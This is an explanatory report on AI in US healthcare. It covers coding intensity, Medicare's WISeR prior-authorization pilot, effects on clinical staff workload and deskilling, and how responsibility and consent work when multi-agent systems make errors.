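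The weakest part of the study is its evidence that AI contributed to the increases. Wennberg and colleagues infer AI's role from the pattern of the increases and their timing, which coincided with hospitals adopting the tools. They did not compare bills produced with and without AI. The association reached its larger estimate by looking for hospitals nationwide with patterns like those of known AI users, as it explains in *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*. It says only that the spending "may be" connected with AI or more aggressive coding. About $1.67 billion of that estimate is outpatient spending, although the published study analyzes only inpatient claims. The much smaller estimate for maternity anemia, $22 million, is also reported inconsistently, covering the whole study period in the study but a single year in the association's article.

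The $2.3 billion is therefore an interested party's projection. The claim that billing became more intensive has better support. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found a similar shift in outpatient visits at six large health systems that had adopted AI scribes, and gives fuller documentation as the likely reason. More accurate bills can still raise spending, because insurers set their prices when hospitals recorded less.

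Some insurers have responded with algorithms that automatically lower the billing level of visits that look too expensive. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers often do this without reading the medical record. The Peterson institute warns that such cuts could be hardest on hospitals that never adopted AI, which tend to be smaller, rural or independent. These hospitals would be like the side that gets 6 in the payoff table. Patients can also pay more, through their share of a larger bill or through higher premiums.

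### Medicare's pilot

The best evidence on AI-assisted review in routine care comes from the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs US Medicare, began this six-year pilot in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Before the pilot, traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, rarely required prior authorization.

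A different company reviews requests in each state. Its software can approve a request quickly, but a clinician must review every refusal, as Virtix Health, the Washington contractor, tells doctors. A hospital may treat the patient without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and the hospital may get nothing.

The government has a serious case for checking some of these services. Average spending on each use of a skin substitute rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to figures from the health policy organization KFF in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on the pilot's services in 2024. The pilot excludes emergencies and treatments where a delay could put patients at substantial risk. CBS News' *Medicare's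 AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS center in charge of the pilot, says it aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

CMS expects an answer within three days for routine requests and one day for urgent ones. Answers at the University of Washington's hospitals still took 15 to 20 days on average, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement to Deny Care*, a report from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposes the pilot. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight weeks. The report describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman whose back pain kept him from leaving the house until an injection allowed him to walk again. The reviewer denied the injection on March 4 and approved it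 on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first application.

In Washington, only 47% of Virtix's decisions through March 30 were approvals, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, which published the figure for an advocacy group that wants to end the pilot. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the same newsletter, reports officials' estimate that about 62% of requests in Texas succeeded on the first try. A low approval rate might reflect bad decisions, unnecessary procedures or incomplete forms from hospitals new to the process. Independent doctors would have to review a sample of the refused requests to tell which.

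Critics are also suspicious of how the companies are paid. The companies receive a share of the spending they avert, which the American Heart Association put at 10% to 20%, according to *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (Howie, 2026). Low quality scores reduce a company's payment by only 5% to 10%, according to records obtained by EFF, a digital-rights group. At a 15% share, a company that refuses a $1,000 procedure would earn $150 if the refusal stands, or $135 after the largest reduction for low quality scores.

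Some doctors blame AI for particular mistakes. An Oklahoma radiologist told CBS News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the reviewer cited numbness when refusing the procedure. The head of the Oklahoma contractor said he hadn't heard of any AI hallucinations. Without the company's logs, outsiders can't tell whether the software or a person misread the record.

The agency responded to the Washington complaints by saying it had no evidence of inappropriate denials at that time, Healthcare Dive reported. It later ordered Virtix to submit a plan to correct its late decisions. By November 2026, records showed that CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or corrective plans in the first three months, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. CMS still plans to expand the model and would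 exempt doctors with a good record from the requirement.

The pilot has reduced the amount of care patients receive. A research letter in *JAMA* by Neprash and Barnett, described in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other covered services by 19.5%, relative to their earlier levels. The researchers don't yet know whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

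It's also unclear how much of the drop came from AI, because the pilot introduced a new approval requirement, new companies paid from savings, and new software all at once. Some delays had ordinary causes. For example, Virtix's website let only the employee who submitted a request follow it up, so a request could stall if that person was out sick. The pilot is good evidence about the effects of AI-assisted review as Medicare introduced it. But it doesn't prove that interacting agents harmed anyone, because no study has tracked what software the hospitals used or whether it exchanged messages with the reviewers' systems.

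### Does AI deny care?

UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer told reporters in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care, and Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements. Fast approval of simple requests benefits patients.

Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners told TechTarget that the insurers' statement is technically true but incomplete, because the software selects which cases clinicians review. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. Its software approves 700, and clinicians review the other 300 and refuse 90. The software has not denied any requests, but it has selected the 300 patients who face a 30% chance of refusal. If it misreads a record, it can send a straightforward case to review.

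Sutter's company works for hospitals, so she isn't neutral either, but an insurer could check her argument with its own data. It could have clinicians review a random sample of all requests without seeing how the software sorted them, then compare their decisions with those made through the usual process. Sutter asks insurers to publish approval rates, denial rates, successful appeals and waiting times separately for requests that the software sends to review and those it doesn't. Most insurers don't provide this much detail.

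### Limits on AI in coverage decisions

The main federal rule on prior authorization, CMS's 2024 Interoperability and Prior Authorization rule, deals with speed and data exchange more than AI. Insurers subject to the rule must answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days. By January 1, 2027, they must also provide a digital connection that hospital software can use to look up requirements and receive decisions. The rule applies to Medicare Advantage, Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes), the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans on the federal insurance marketplace. Participants in the Peterson workshop wanted similar requirements for other commercial plans.

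The digital connection should reduce delays caused by missing information and will make it easier for a hospital's agent to deal directly with an insurer's. It doesn't require insurers to agree on which treatments are necessary. In a separate, voluntary commitment, more than 50 insurers have promised to answer at least 80% of complete electronic requests in real time by 2027.

The WISeR pilot has the clearest federal limit on AI itself: software may not make the final decision to refuse payment. Many states have also passed laws, which KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reviews alongside federal protections. Arizona limits AI's role in healthcare decisions, but the president of the state's medical association told Medscape Medical News (2026) that the law doesn't apply to Medicare or Medicaid. An Arizona patient in the pilot would therefore depend on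 the pilot's own requirement for clinician review. In 2026, legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced legislation to restrict insurers from using AI to lower hospital bills.

Requiring a clinician to make every denial would not cover the sorting that Sutter describes. Workshop participants suggested requiring insurers to publish their medical policies in a form software can read, and to give a clear reason and next steps with each decision. In the physical therapy example, the hospital would then know before sending the request that the insurer could approve 12 sessions. The patient could start those while the hospital and insurer argued about the other six.

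## How does the work of hospital staff change?

When an agent takes over a task, someone on the staff usually has to check its work. Doctors, nurses and clerks may spend less time typing and phoning, and more time reading and correcting what the software did. Whether that improves their working day depends on how long the checking takes, who has to do it, and what the hospital does with any time saved.

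Direct evidence on agents comes from one interview study about what staff expect and one small pilot of a tool that drafts summaries. Researchers have more often measured how staff are affected by AI scribes and by software that spots polyps during colonoscopy, but those tools don't carry out tasks on their own.

### What doctors and nurses expect

For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers, who work in occupational medicine, sent requests to 30 clinics and departments, and interested staff volunteered. Each video interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The team coded the transcripts and developed five themes from them, a method that relies on the researchers' interpretation. A second researcher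 read five of the transcripts to challenge the first reading.

Staff expected to hand tasks over to agents but remain responsible for the results. They could imagine agents booking appointments, coordinating referrals, writing documentation and managing discharges. They were more worried about agents acting alone in clinical work that involves risk or judgement. In both kinds of work, they expected to monitor the agents and step in when an agent made a mistake.

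Most of these statements are predictions, because the participants' workplaces did not yet routinely use such agents. Each interview also began with a briefing that described agents as pursuing goals and starting actions on their own, which may have shaped the answers. The study didn't measure workload, stress or burnout. It is a good guide to the problems a hospital should look for, but not to how many of its staff will have them.

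### Checking as a job of its own

One nurse said, "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts." Mache and colleagues call the new work second-order workload, which comes from supervising a task instead of doing it. It includes reading the agent's output, correcting errors and handling the cases the agent can't.

An agent saves staff time only if checking its results and fixing the wrong ones takes less time, on average, than the task used to take. Suppose a nurse needs 10 minutes to arrange a patient's follow-up care. An agent now does it, and she checks the result in 3 minutes. If one result in five is wrong and takes her 10 minutes to redo, she spends an average of 5 minutes per patient (3 + 0.2 × 10) and saves half her time. But if checking takes 6 minutes, because she has to open several parts of the record, and two results in five are wrong, she spends an average of 10 minutes (6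 + 0.4 × 10) and saves no time.

An agent may save time for one member of staff while another has to check its work. An agent that books scans could save a clerk five minutes but take three minutes of a nurse's time, because only the nurse can tell whether the date suits the patient's condition. Staff would save time on average, but the nurse's day would get longer. A hospital therefore has to measure the change in time separately for each group of staff.

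Time is also an incomplete measure of the load. Some participants worried that watching several automated processes at once would break up their attention. One nurse expected that staff would never feel finished, because the system would keep running after they finished their own work. A hospital could limit this by having staff hand over an agent's open tasks at the end of each shift, as nurses already do with patients, so that one named person on duty is watching those tasks.

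### The MedAgentBrief pilot

When a patient leaves the hospital, doctors write a discharge summary to tell the patient's other doctors what happened during the stay. Writing one can take 15 to 30 minutes, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). Stanford researchers built an agent-based tool, MedAgentBrief, to draft the account of the stay. They tested it on a real ward and published their results in *JAMA Network Open*.

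MedAgentBrief ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each night it wrote a first draft from the patient's admission notes and latest progress note, revised it using the other notes in date order, and added cross-checks and citations. The doctors received the drafts by secure email in the morning and could ignore them. The tool did not place orders or change the health record, so it had far less freedom than the agents that Mache and colleagues asked about.

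The pilot lasted 10 weeks, from August to October 2025, on a 24-bed unit with 11 physicians. The tool produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and the physicians used its text in 219 (57%) of the final summaries. They gave feedback on 100 drafts and found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in 2.

They rated 88 of the 100 drafts as harmless if left unedited, 11 as potentially causing mild harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. (Stanford's announcement gives 21 for mild harm, which would bring the total to 110.) In the most serious case, a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The draft left out that the nine-day treatment was complete and that the oral drug was meant to prevent a different problem. Two independent reviewers later judged the draft to pose no risk.

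According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the drafts sometimes did not make clear to the next reader that a diagnosis was uncertain or that doctors were considering others. This is how possible heart failure came to be treated as a known diagnosis in the earlier example of a feedback loop.

The effect on the physicians was mixed:

- **Exhaustion.** The mean score on a scale from 0 to 4 fell from 1.75 to 1.20 among the ten physicians who completed both surveys. The change was statistically significant, but two of the ten had higher scores afterwards.
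- **Mental load.** The mean on a 100-point scale fell from 57.5 to 52.3, which was not significant. Three of the ten reported a higher load.
- **Time.** Records from before the pilot were available for seven physicians. Five became faster and two slower. The largest reduction was 2.9 minutes per summary, from 10.7 to 7.8, and it was not significant.

TechTarget gives 2.9 minutes as the average saving, but Stanford describes the savings as three minutes at best. The 384 discharges come to about 3.5 per physician per week, so saving 2.9 minutes on each would free only about 10 minutes of a physician's week. The physicians thought they were saving more than 10 minutes on each summary. The researchers suspect that revising a draft felt easier than starting with an empty page, which would also explain why exhaustion fell even though the physicians saved little time.

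April Liang, a hospital physician and one of the researchers, found the drafts most helpful for complex patients she had met shortly before they went home. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anemia. But doctors are least able to check these patients' summaries from memory, so they may also be least likely to notice when a draft omits something.

### What ten weeks on one ward can establish

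The pilot is good evidence that doctors will use such a tool without being told to, and it gives a first idea of what the drafts get wrong, but it is much weaker evidence that the tool reduced exhaustion. The pilot had no comparison group, so a quieter autumn, the novelty of the project or the attention of the researchers could have produced part of the change. With only ten people, two or three unusual scores can also move the mean a lot. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the tool to some wards at random and compare them with wards that work as before.

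The safety results have a similar limit, because 100 drafts are too few to rule out rare but severe errors. Most of the feedback was also on drafts the physicians used. They commented on 40% of those but only 7% of the unused ones, which may have been worse.

MedAgentBrief stayed in routine use for about six months after the pilot. Stanford turned it off in April 2026, before the supplier of its health record software introduced a similar tool. The pilot's results don't automatically apply to the replacement, and the researchers plan to develop a way to evaluate vendors' tools.

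### Relief from paperwork

Larger studies of AI scribes support the idea that help with writing can reduce clinicians' exhaustion. At Mass General Brigham, 50.6% of surveyed clinicians met the criteria for burnout before using a scribe and 29.4% did after 42 days, according to *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout*. Surveys at 84 days showed a similar drop, from 52.6% to 30.7%. The slight rise in the share who felt professionally fulfilled was not statistically significant.

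More than a third of those clinicians used the AI's drafts in fewer than a quarter of their visits. Either the heavier users benefited greatly, or something besides the saved writing helped. *Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts among healthcare professionals*, a systematic review, describes a Stanford study that also found lower workload and burnout with a scribe, though the study's researchers wanted more objective measurements and more varied participants. A 2026 review cited by Mache and colleagues found moderate-certainty evidence that scribes reduce mental load and low-certainty evidence on burnout.

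These benefits may not carry over to agents that act on their own. A doctor who reads a scribe's note was present for the visit and can compare the note with what she remembers. If an agent rearranges referrals overnight, no staff member sees it happen, and the doctor has to reconstruct the reasons before she can judge the result. The same review found mixed effects on mental load for AI that supports diagnosis and other clinical decisions.

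### Control over the working day

Staff can also lose influence over how they work. If an orchestrator decides which task comes next and when, a nurse may spend the shift responding to its queue instead of setting her own priorities. One physician in the German interviews expected to lose control gradually as the system made more of the decisions. Others expected to become supervisors who set limits and handle exceptions, and did not see this as a loss.

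Mache and colleagues point out that a very capable agent can work under close supervision, while a simple one can do a large task with hardly any. Hospitals can therefore decide how much control staff keep. Participants wanted clear boundaries between what the system may do and what people must do, an explanation of why it acted, and a way to overrule it. They also wanted to help design the workflow. One nurse predicted that without training and involvement, staff would either reject the system or trust it blindly.

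Scheduling software could affect staff even if it plays no part in clinical decisions. Suppose a clinic books 20 patients a day and three usually cancel. If an agent fills every gap, three more patients get an appointment and staff see 20 people instead of 17, about 18% more, although no one decided to increase their workload. Nurses also lose the time they used to finish their notes and call relatives.

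Hospitals may use the time that agents save to care for more patients. Jim Whitfill, chief transformation officer at HonorHealth, told Becker's Hospital Review that its agents had enabled staff to care for more patients with the same resources. This is good for patients who are waiting, but he gave no figures on how it affected staff. According to TechTarget, the MedAgentBrief researchers warned that time savings could lead to higher demands on staff and cancel the reduction in burnout.

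The evidence for both of these risks is still weak. The fear of losing control comes from interviews about the future. Scheduling in those interviews mostly meant patients' appointments, so we don't yet know how nurses would respond to an agent that assigned their shifts. Hospitals that try such an agent could track overtime, missed breaks and patients per nurse alongside the usual figures on waiting times.

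### Blame for an agent's actions

A physician in the German study did not expect to be able to say, "The AI did it, not me." Nurses' more immediate concern was that a patient who suffers from an agent's mistake will complain to the nurse at the bedside, who has to deal with it even if she had no part in the decision. Staff can face complaints, internal reviews and guilt long before a court considers legal liability.

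The risk is greatest when a person formally supervises an agent but can't see or stop what it does. Suppose an agent cancels a blood test at 3 a.m., and the ward's nurse learns of it only when the doctor asks for the result. If the agent works under a clinician's login, whoever investigates the missing test may start with that clinician, who didn't cancel it.

Mache and colleagues argue that staff can't reasonably take full responsibility for actions they can't observe, understand, interrupt or reconstruct. They would separate responsibility for the system, which includes choosing, testing and monitoring it, from responsibility for a decision about one patient. In the example, whoever allowed the agent to cancel tests without notice should be held responsible for that setting. The nurse should be held responsible only if she received a warning and had the time and authority to act on it.

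Participants in both professions expected to carry this responsibility, which makes the concern credible. But the study does not report how many times a hospital has blamed someone for an agent's action.

### Deskilling

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task. *Ontological deskilling* summarizes the usual explanation: clinicians practice less, leave part of the thinking to the software, and move from doing the work to monitoring it. Experienced staff may get worse at the task. Trainees may never learn it, which some authors call "never-skilling".

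The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Detection software marks possible polyps on the live video. Unlike the agents discussed so far, this software does one task and takes no action, and the doctor carries out the whole examination. Researchers can measure a doctor's skill by how often the examinations find an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

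*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics had begun to use AI (Budzyń et al., 2025). In examinations performed without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the clinics began to use it and 22.4% after. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing, because a comparison over time can't rule out other causes, such as a change in which patients the doctors examined without AI.

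The study drew several replies. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, describe the change as skill reallocation. If the software reliably looks for polyps, doctors may pay more attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. This becomes dangerous only if the software fails or misleads them and they can no longer manage without it. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen with AI assistance, which would fit a habit of waiting for the software's marks.

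Budzyń and colleagues answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They added that trials showing a benefit from AI may overstate it if regular use makes doctors worse at unassisted examinations, because the comparison group could then do worse than it would have before AI arrived.

A later trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. The doctors worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

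| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland (adenomas) | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced, Norway (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Neither their results nor those of the experienced doctors changed significantly between the first and last phases. Of the six experienced doctors, three found fewer polyps at the end and three found more.

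Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) describes another long-term study that found no evidence of deskilling, even though its endoscopists also worked both with and without AI during the same period. Alternating between the two therefore can't fully explain the loss in Poland.

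The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss either. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and almost a year and a half of extra practice could have hidden a decline. Some evidence even points to a lasting benefit for beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned with AI later performed better on quality measures. However, their study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists.

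These studies suggest that deskilling is a plausible risk in colonoscopy, though its size is unknown. The risk could be larger with agents, because an agent may take over the whole task. For example, a junior doctor who only edits discharge summaries drafted by an agent gets little practice at deciding which of a patient's fifty notes mattered, and she needs that same skill to catch an omission in the draft.

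The European Society for Organ Transplantation, in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, wants AI to augment human expertise and recommends regular "AI-off" practice, in which clinicians work without the software. The British Society of Echocardiography warns in *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* that staff who don't stay actively engaged may come to rely on AI too much and make more errors. Van de Sande and colleagues also propose that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately. For discharge summaries, a trainee could write one in ten unaided and then compare it with the agent's draft. This takes up some of the time the tool saves, so a hospital has to account for it when calculating the savings.

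### Jobs

The most exposed jobs are mainly in administration, where hospitals use agents most. Becker's Hospital Review doesn't expect agents to replace doctors or nurses soon.

Intermountain's claim that its human-resources service does the work of about 40 full-time positions is the most concrete figure, but it is hard to interpret. If the service took a year to resolve its 35,000 questions, 40 people working 2,000 hours each would have spent more than two hours on each question. Intermountain's ticket-sorting agent saves eight minutes per ticket, and at that rate the 35,000 questions would amount to a little over two full-time jobs. Answering a question about parental leave may well take longer than routing a ticket, and the service may have resolved the questions in less than a year, but the gap is large enough that Intermountain would need to explain how it calculated the 40 positions.

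Use of the service also grew more than tenfold in a year. Employees may now be asking questions that they would once have looked up themselves or left unanswered, and answering those questions doesn't replace anyone's work.

Intermountain did not say that it had cut 40 jobs. Its chief information officer, Ryan Smith, said the agents let staff spend more time on complex, higher-value interactions. Even without layoffs, a hospital can shrink a department by not replacing people who leave. The number of human-resources staff before and after Intermountain introduced the agent, and the number of questions that still reach a person, would show much more about how the work changed than an equivalent in full-time positions.

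## Who is responsible for harm, and what are patients owed?

When several agents contribute to a mistake, more than one person or company is usually responsible, but in different ways. The company that combined the agents may deserve blame for a bad design, the hospital may owe the patient compensation, and the doctor who signed off may owe the patient an explanation. US law still places most of the liability on doctors and hospitals. The evidence on these questions is mainly philosophical arguments, interviews, legal commentary and literature reviews, and very little of it comes from hospitals that use multi-agent systems.

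### One wrong potassium value

An invented case shows how responsibility can spread. A woman with heart failure brings a scanned blood test from a small clinic.

1. A laboratory agent reads her potassium as 3.9 instead of 5.9. The normal range is about 3.5 to 5.0.
2. A planning agent takes 3.9 as fact and proposes spironolactone, a heart drug that can raise potassium.
3. A drug-safety agent reads the scan itself and objects that her potassium is already too high.
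4. The orchestrator follows a rule that drops objections from a single agent, so it passes on the plan without the objection.
5. A doctor sees the plan and the value 3.9, and signs. A week later the patient develops a dangerous heart rhythm.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The plan and the wrong value, but not the objection | She could have opened the scan, if she had time |
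| Hospital | Many outside results arrive as scans, and doctors have about two minutes per plan | It could have tested the system on scans, given doctors more time and insisted on seeing objections |
| Integrator (the company that combined the agents) | The orchestrator drops single objections | It could have changed the rule |
| Model developer | Its model sometimes misreads numbers in scans | It could have improved the model or published its error rate |

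The doctor acted last but knew the least about how the system had reached its plan. The integrator had the most control over the hidden objection. If the hospital had asked for fewer alerts and the integrator had written the rule in response, the two would share the blame for it. If the doctor had seen the objection and ignored it, she would bear much more of the blame.

An investigator would need a detailed log to establish these facts. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording each agent's identity, input, output and confidence, which agent used the output next, and whether a person overrode it. Without that log, the clearest evidence in the potassium case would be the doctor's signature.

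### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers argue that AI can cause harm for which nobody is responsible, a problem they call a responsibility gap. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, traces the argument to Andreas Matthias. People are usually responsible for an outcome only if they could reasonably have known about it and had some control over it. Matthias argued that neither condition is met when a machine changes its own rules while it runs, because its users and developers can't predict what it will do. The machine can't be responsible either, because it has no values to judge and can't suffer punishment.

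Using several agents adds what Xie and colleagues call the "many hands" problem, in which everyone contributes but nobody controls the whole. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a similar gap in human groups, which can be responsible for a decision even when no single member is. It cites a proof by Braham and van Hees that one kind of group decision can avoid both this gap and fragmented responsibility only if one member determines the result alone. Hospitals seem to follow this solution when they make a doctor the final decision-maker. In the potassium case, though, the orchestrator had already removed the information the doctor needed to decide.

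The case supports only part of the gap argument. Nobody could have predicted that the model would misread this particular digit, although the developer knew that such errors happen. But whoever wrote the rule that hid the objection could have foreseen the danger. In most of the designs described so far, the underlying model stays the same during use, so Matthias's argument fits them less well than it fits systems that retrain themselves or build up a long memory. The gap would be wider if nobody had written such a rule and the orchestrator had come to ignore the drug-safety agent because staff had dismissed its earlier objections.

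*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think the gap can't be closed "fatalists" and people who think existing institutions can absorb it "deflationists". *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a way for institutions to do so. Each party receives a share of the responsibility for a harm, and whatever remains goes to institutions, so that the total is always 1:

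sum of the parties' shares + institutional share = 1

Suppose investigators assign 40% of the responsibility to the integrator, 20% to the hospital, 15% to the developer and 10% to the doctor. The remaining 15% would go to institutions, such as a body that certified the system without testing it on scans. An institution bears this share if it had the authority and capacity to close or absorb the gap through standards, certification, monitoring, incident response or compensation, but failed to do so.

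The shares add up to 100% because the definition requires it, so the formula doesn't prove that every harm has somebody to blame. It is more convincing as a rule about preparation. A hospital can't predict every misreading, but before switching the system on it can decide who will investigate, who will talk to the patient and who will pay. The woman would then get an explanation and compensation even if nobody was at fault for the misreading. Medicine already deals with such harms, including allergic reactions that no test could have predicted.

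### Blame, duty and liability

People can be morally responsible for a harm without being to blame for it. Giubilini uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver should still apologize and explain what happened. On Maximilian Kiener's account, people are answerable for a harm if they helped cause it and had an obligation to prevent it. By this standard, the doctor owes her patient an explanation even if it was reasonable for her to trust a plausible number. Giubilini considers only cases in which a person makes the final decision, so his discussion applies less to agents that act without approval.

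Professional duty comes from a person's role. Xu and colleagues describe separating recommendation, authorization and execution, with the clinician who approves a treatment remaining the decision-maker of record. The doctor therefore has a duty to check the plan before she signs, even if she had little or no part in designing the system. If she signs without reading it, she fails in that duty even if the potassium value happens to be right and no one is harmed.

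Most respondents in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study about software that helps rule out heart disease, would give professionals all of the responsibility. Some cardiologists hesitated because they couldn't see how the software worked, and those who suggested sharing responsibility were mostly patients. The German staff whom Mache and colleagues interviewed also expected to remain responsible for what agents did. But people's feelings of responsibility don't reliably show who is at fault. Xie and colleagues cite an experiment in which people working with AI agents credited the system for successes and blamed themselves for failures.

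Legal liability determines who must compensate the patient. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says in Tanner's *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (2026) that in most US states, healthcare providers are liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool they use. He describes a "standoff" between health systems and AI developers over who will control the agents and answer for them. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that vendors have limited exposure and that hospitals may share the risk, depending on the facts.

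The American Medical Association wants accountability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. By that standard, the integrator would likely be accountable for the hidden objection in the potassium case. Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) reports that some doctors want more protection. A shield would be fair to the doctor who signed, but it would leave the patient worse off unless someone else became liable instead.

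Xie and colleagues describe a compromise in which vendors are responsible for technical accuracy within stated limits and clinicians are responsible for medical judgement. But if an integrator promises that its system reads 99% of laboratory values correctly, 100 of every 10,000 values can be wrong without breaking the promise. The promise also wouldn't cover the rule that dropped the objection. A hospital would need a contract that covers how the whole system behaves, including its handoffs.

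Lily Li, a lawyer quoted in MedCity News' *Agentic AI Could Push Healthcare Into a Legal Gray Area, Attorney Says*, says it is unclear whether existing malpractice policies would cover a claim if no licensed physician took part in the decision, even if the agent decided correctly. Anderson sees early signs of change in Utah. The state is considering shared liability, and Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has obtained malpractice insurance.

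The threat of a lawsuit could also make doctors worse at checking agents. AJMC reports that jurors may see radiologists as more liable if they disagree with AI that correctly detected a bleed or a cancer. Jurors may be more forgiving if the AI tends to raise false alarms or miss things. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) also describes research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this has a reason to sign a plan she doubts. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI adds that failing to adopt a useful tool could eventually count as harmful, so avoiding AI may not protect a hospital either.

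### What courts have decided

US courts have so far relied on traditional liability rules, and the law on medical AI remains "unsettled", according to an executive of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial*. Recent rulings have mostly concerned access to evidence.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة* ("When medical AI reaches the court") describes two court rulings from 2026, neither of which decided who was at fault. In September, a Texas appeals court rejected a petition by Acclarent, the maker of a navigation system for sinus surgery, over redacted parts of documents in a lawsuit. Two patients who had strokes after operations with the system have sued. One claims the system showed the surgeon the wrong position for the instruments. The company that owns Acclarent says no evidence links the AI to the injuries. In March,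 a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over some documents about an algorithm that the plaintiffs say it used to end coverage.

In a third case, involving a consumer chatbot, a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging negligence and practicing medicine without a license. He claims that ChatGPT told him his symptoms weren't dangerous before doctors found a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs, according to Entrepreneur's *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI*.

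None of these cases divides fault among a doctor, a hospital and the companies behind a multi-agent system. The rulings on documents could still help patients. In the potassium case, the patient's lawyer would need the integrator's records to find out that the drug-safety agent had flagged a problem.

### Consent when many agents are at work

Patients normally consent to a treatment after hearing about its risks, benefits and alternatives. This form of consent works badly for agents that run in the background. If seven agents exchange 30 outputs during a hospital stay, asking the patient to approve each one would delay her care and tell her very little.

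Xie and colleagues recommend telling patients when they are dealing with an agent and when one has substantially influenced their care plan. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* recommends that hospitals also explain how independently the agent acts, what data it uses and how uncertain it is. A general notice could be enough for an agent that files documents. In the potassium case, the doctor could tell the patient that software had read the clinic's blood test, found normal potassium and suggested the drug, and then ask whether this matched what the clinic had told her. If she remembered that it didn't, disclosure would also have helped catch the error. Agreeing to the drug would not make her responsible for the misreading.

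Hospitals can't assume that patients know when AI is involved in their care. Xie and colleagues cite research on robotic surgery that found most patients were unaware of the system's autonomous features. Some US states are beginning to define when patients must be told about AI, according to DelMonico's *AI in Healthcare*, a guide from a directory of lawyers.

Patients can reasonably accept a drug that works for reasons doctors don't fully understand, as long as they know how often it helps and harms. Ranisch and Salloch therefore seem to go too far in suggesting that opaque systems may be inherently incompatible with meaningful informed consent. A more practical problem is that a hospital may not know how often its own combination of agents makes mistakes, in which case it can't tell patients.

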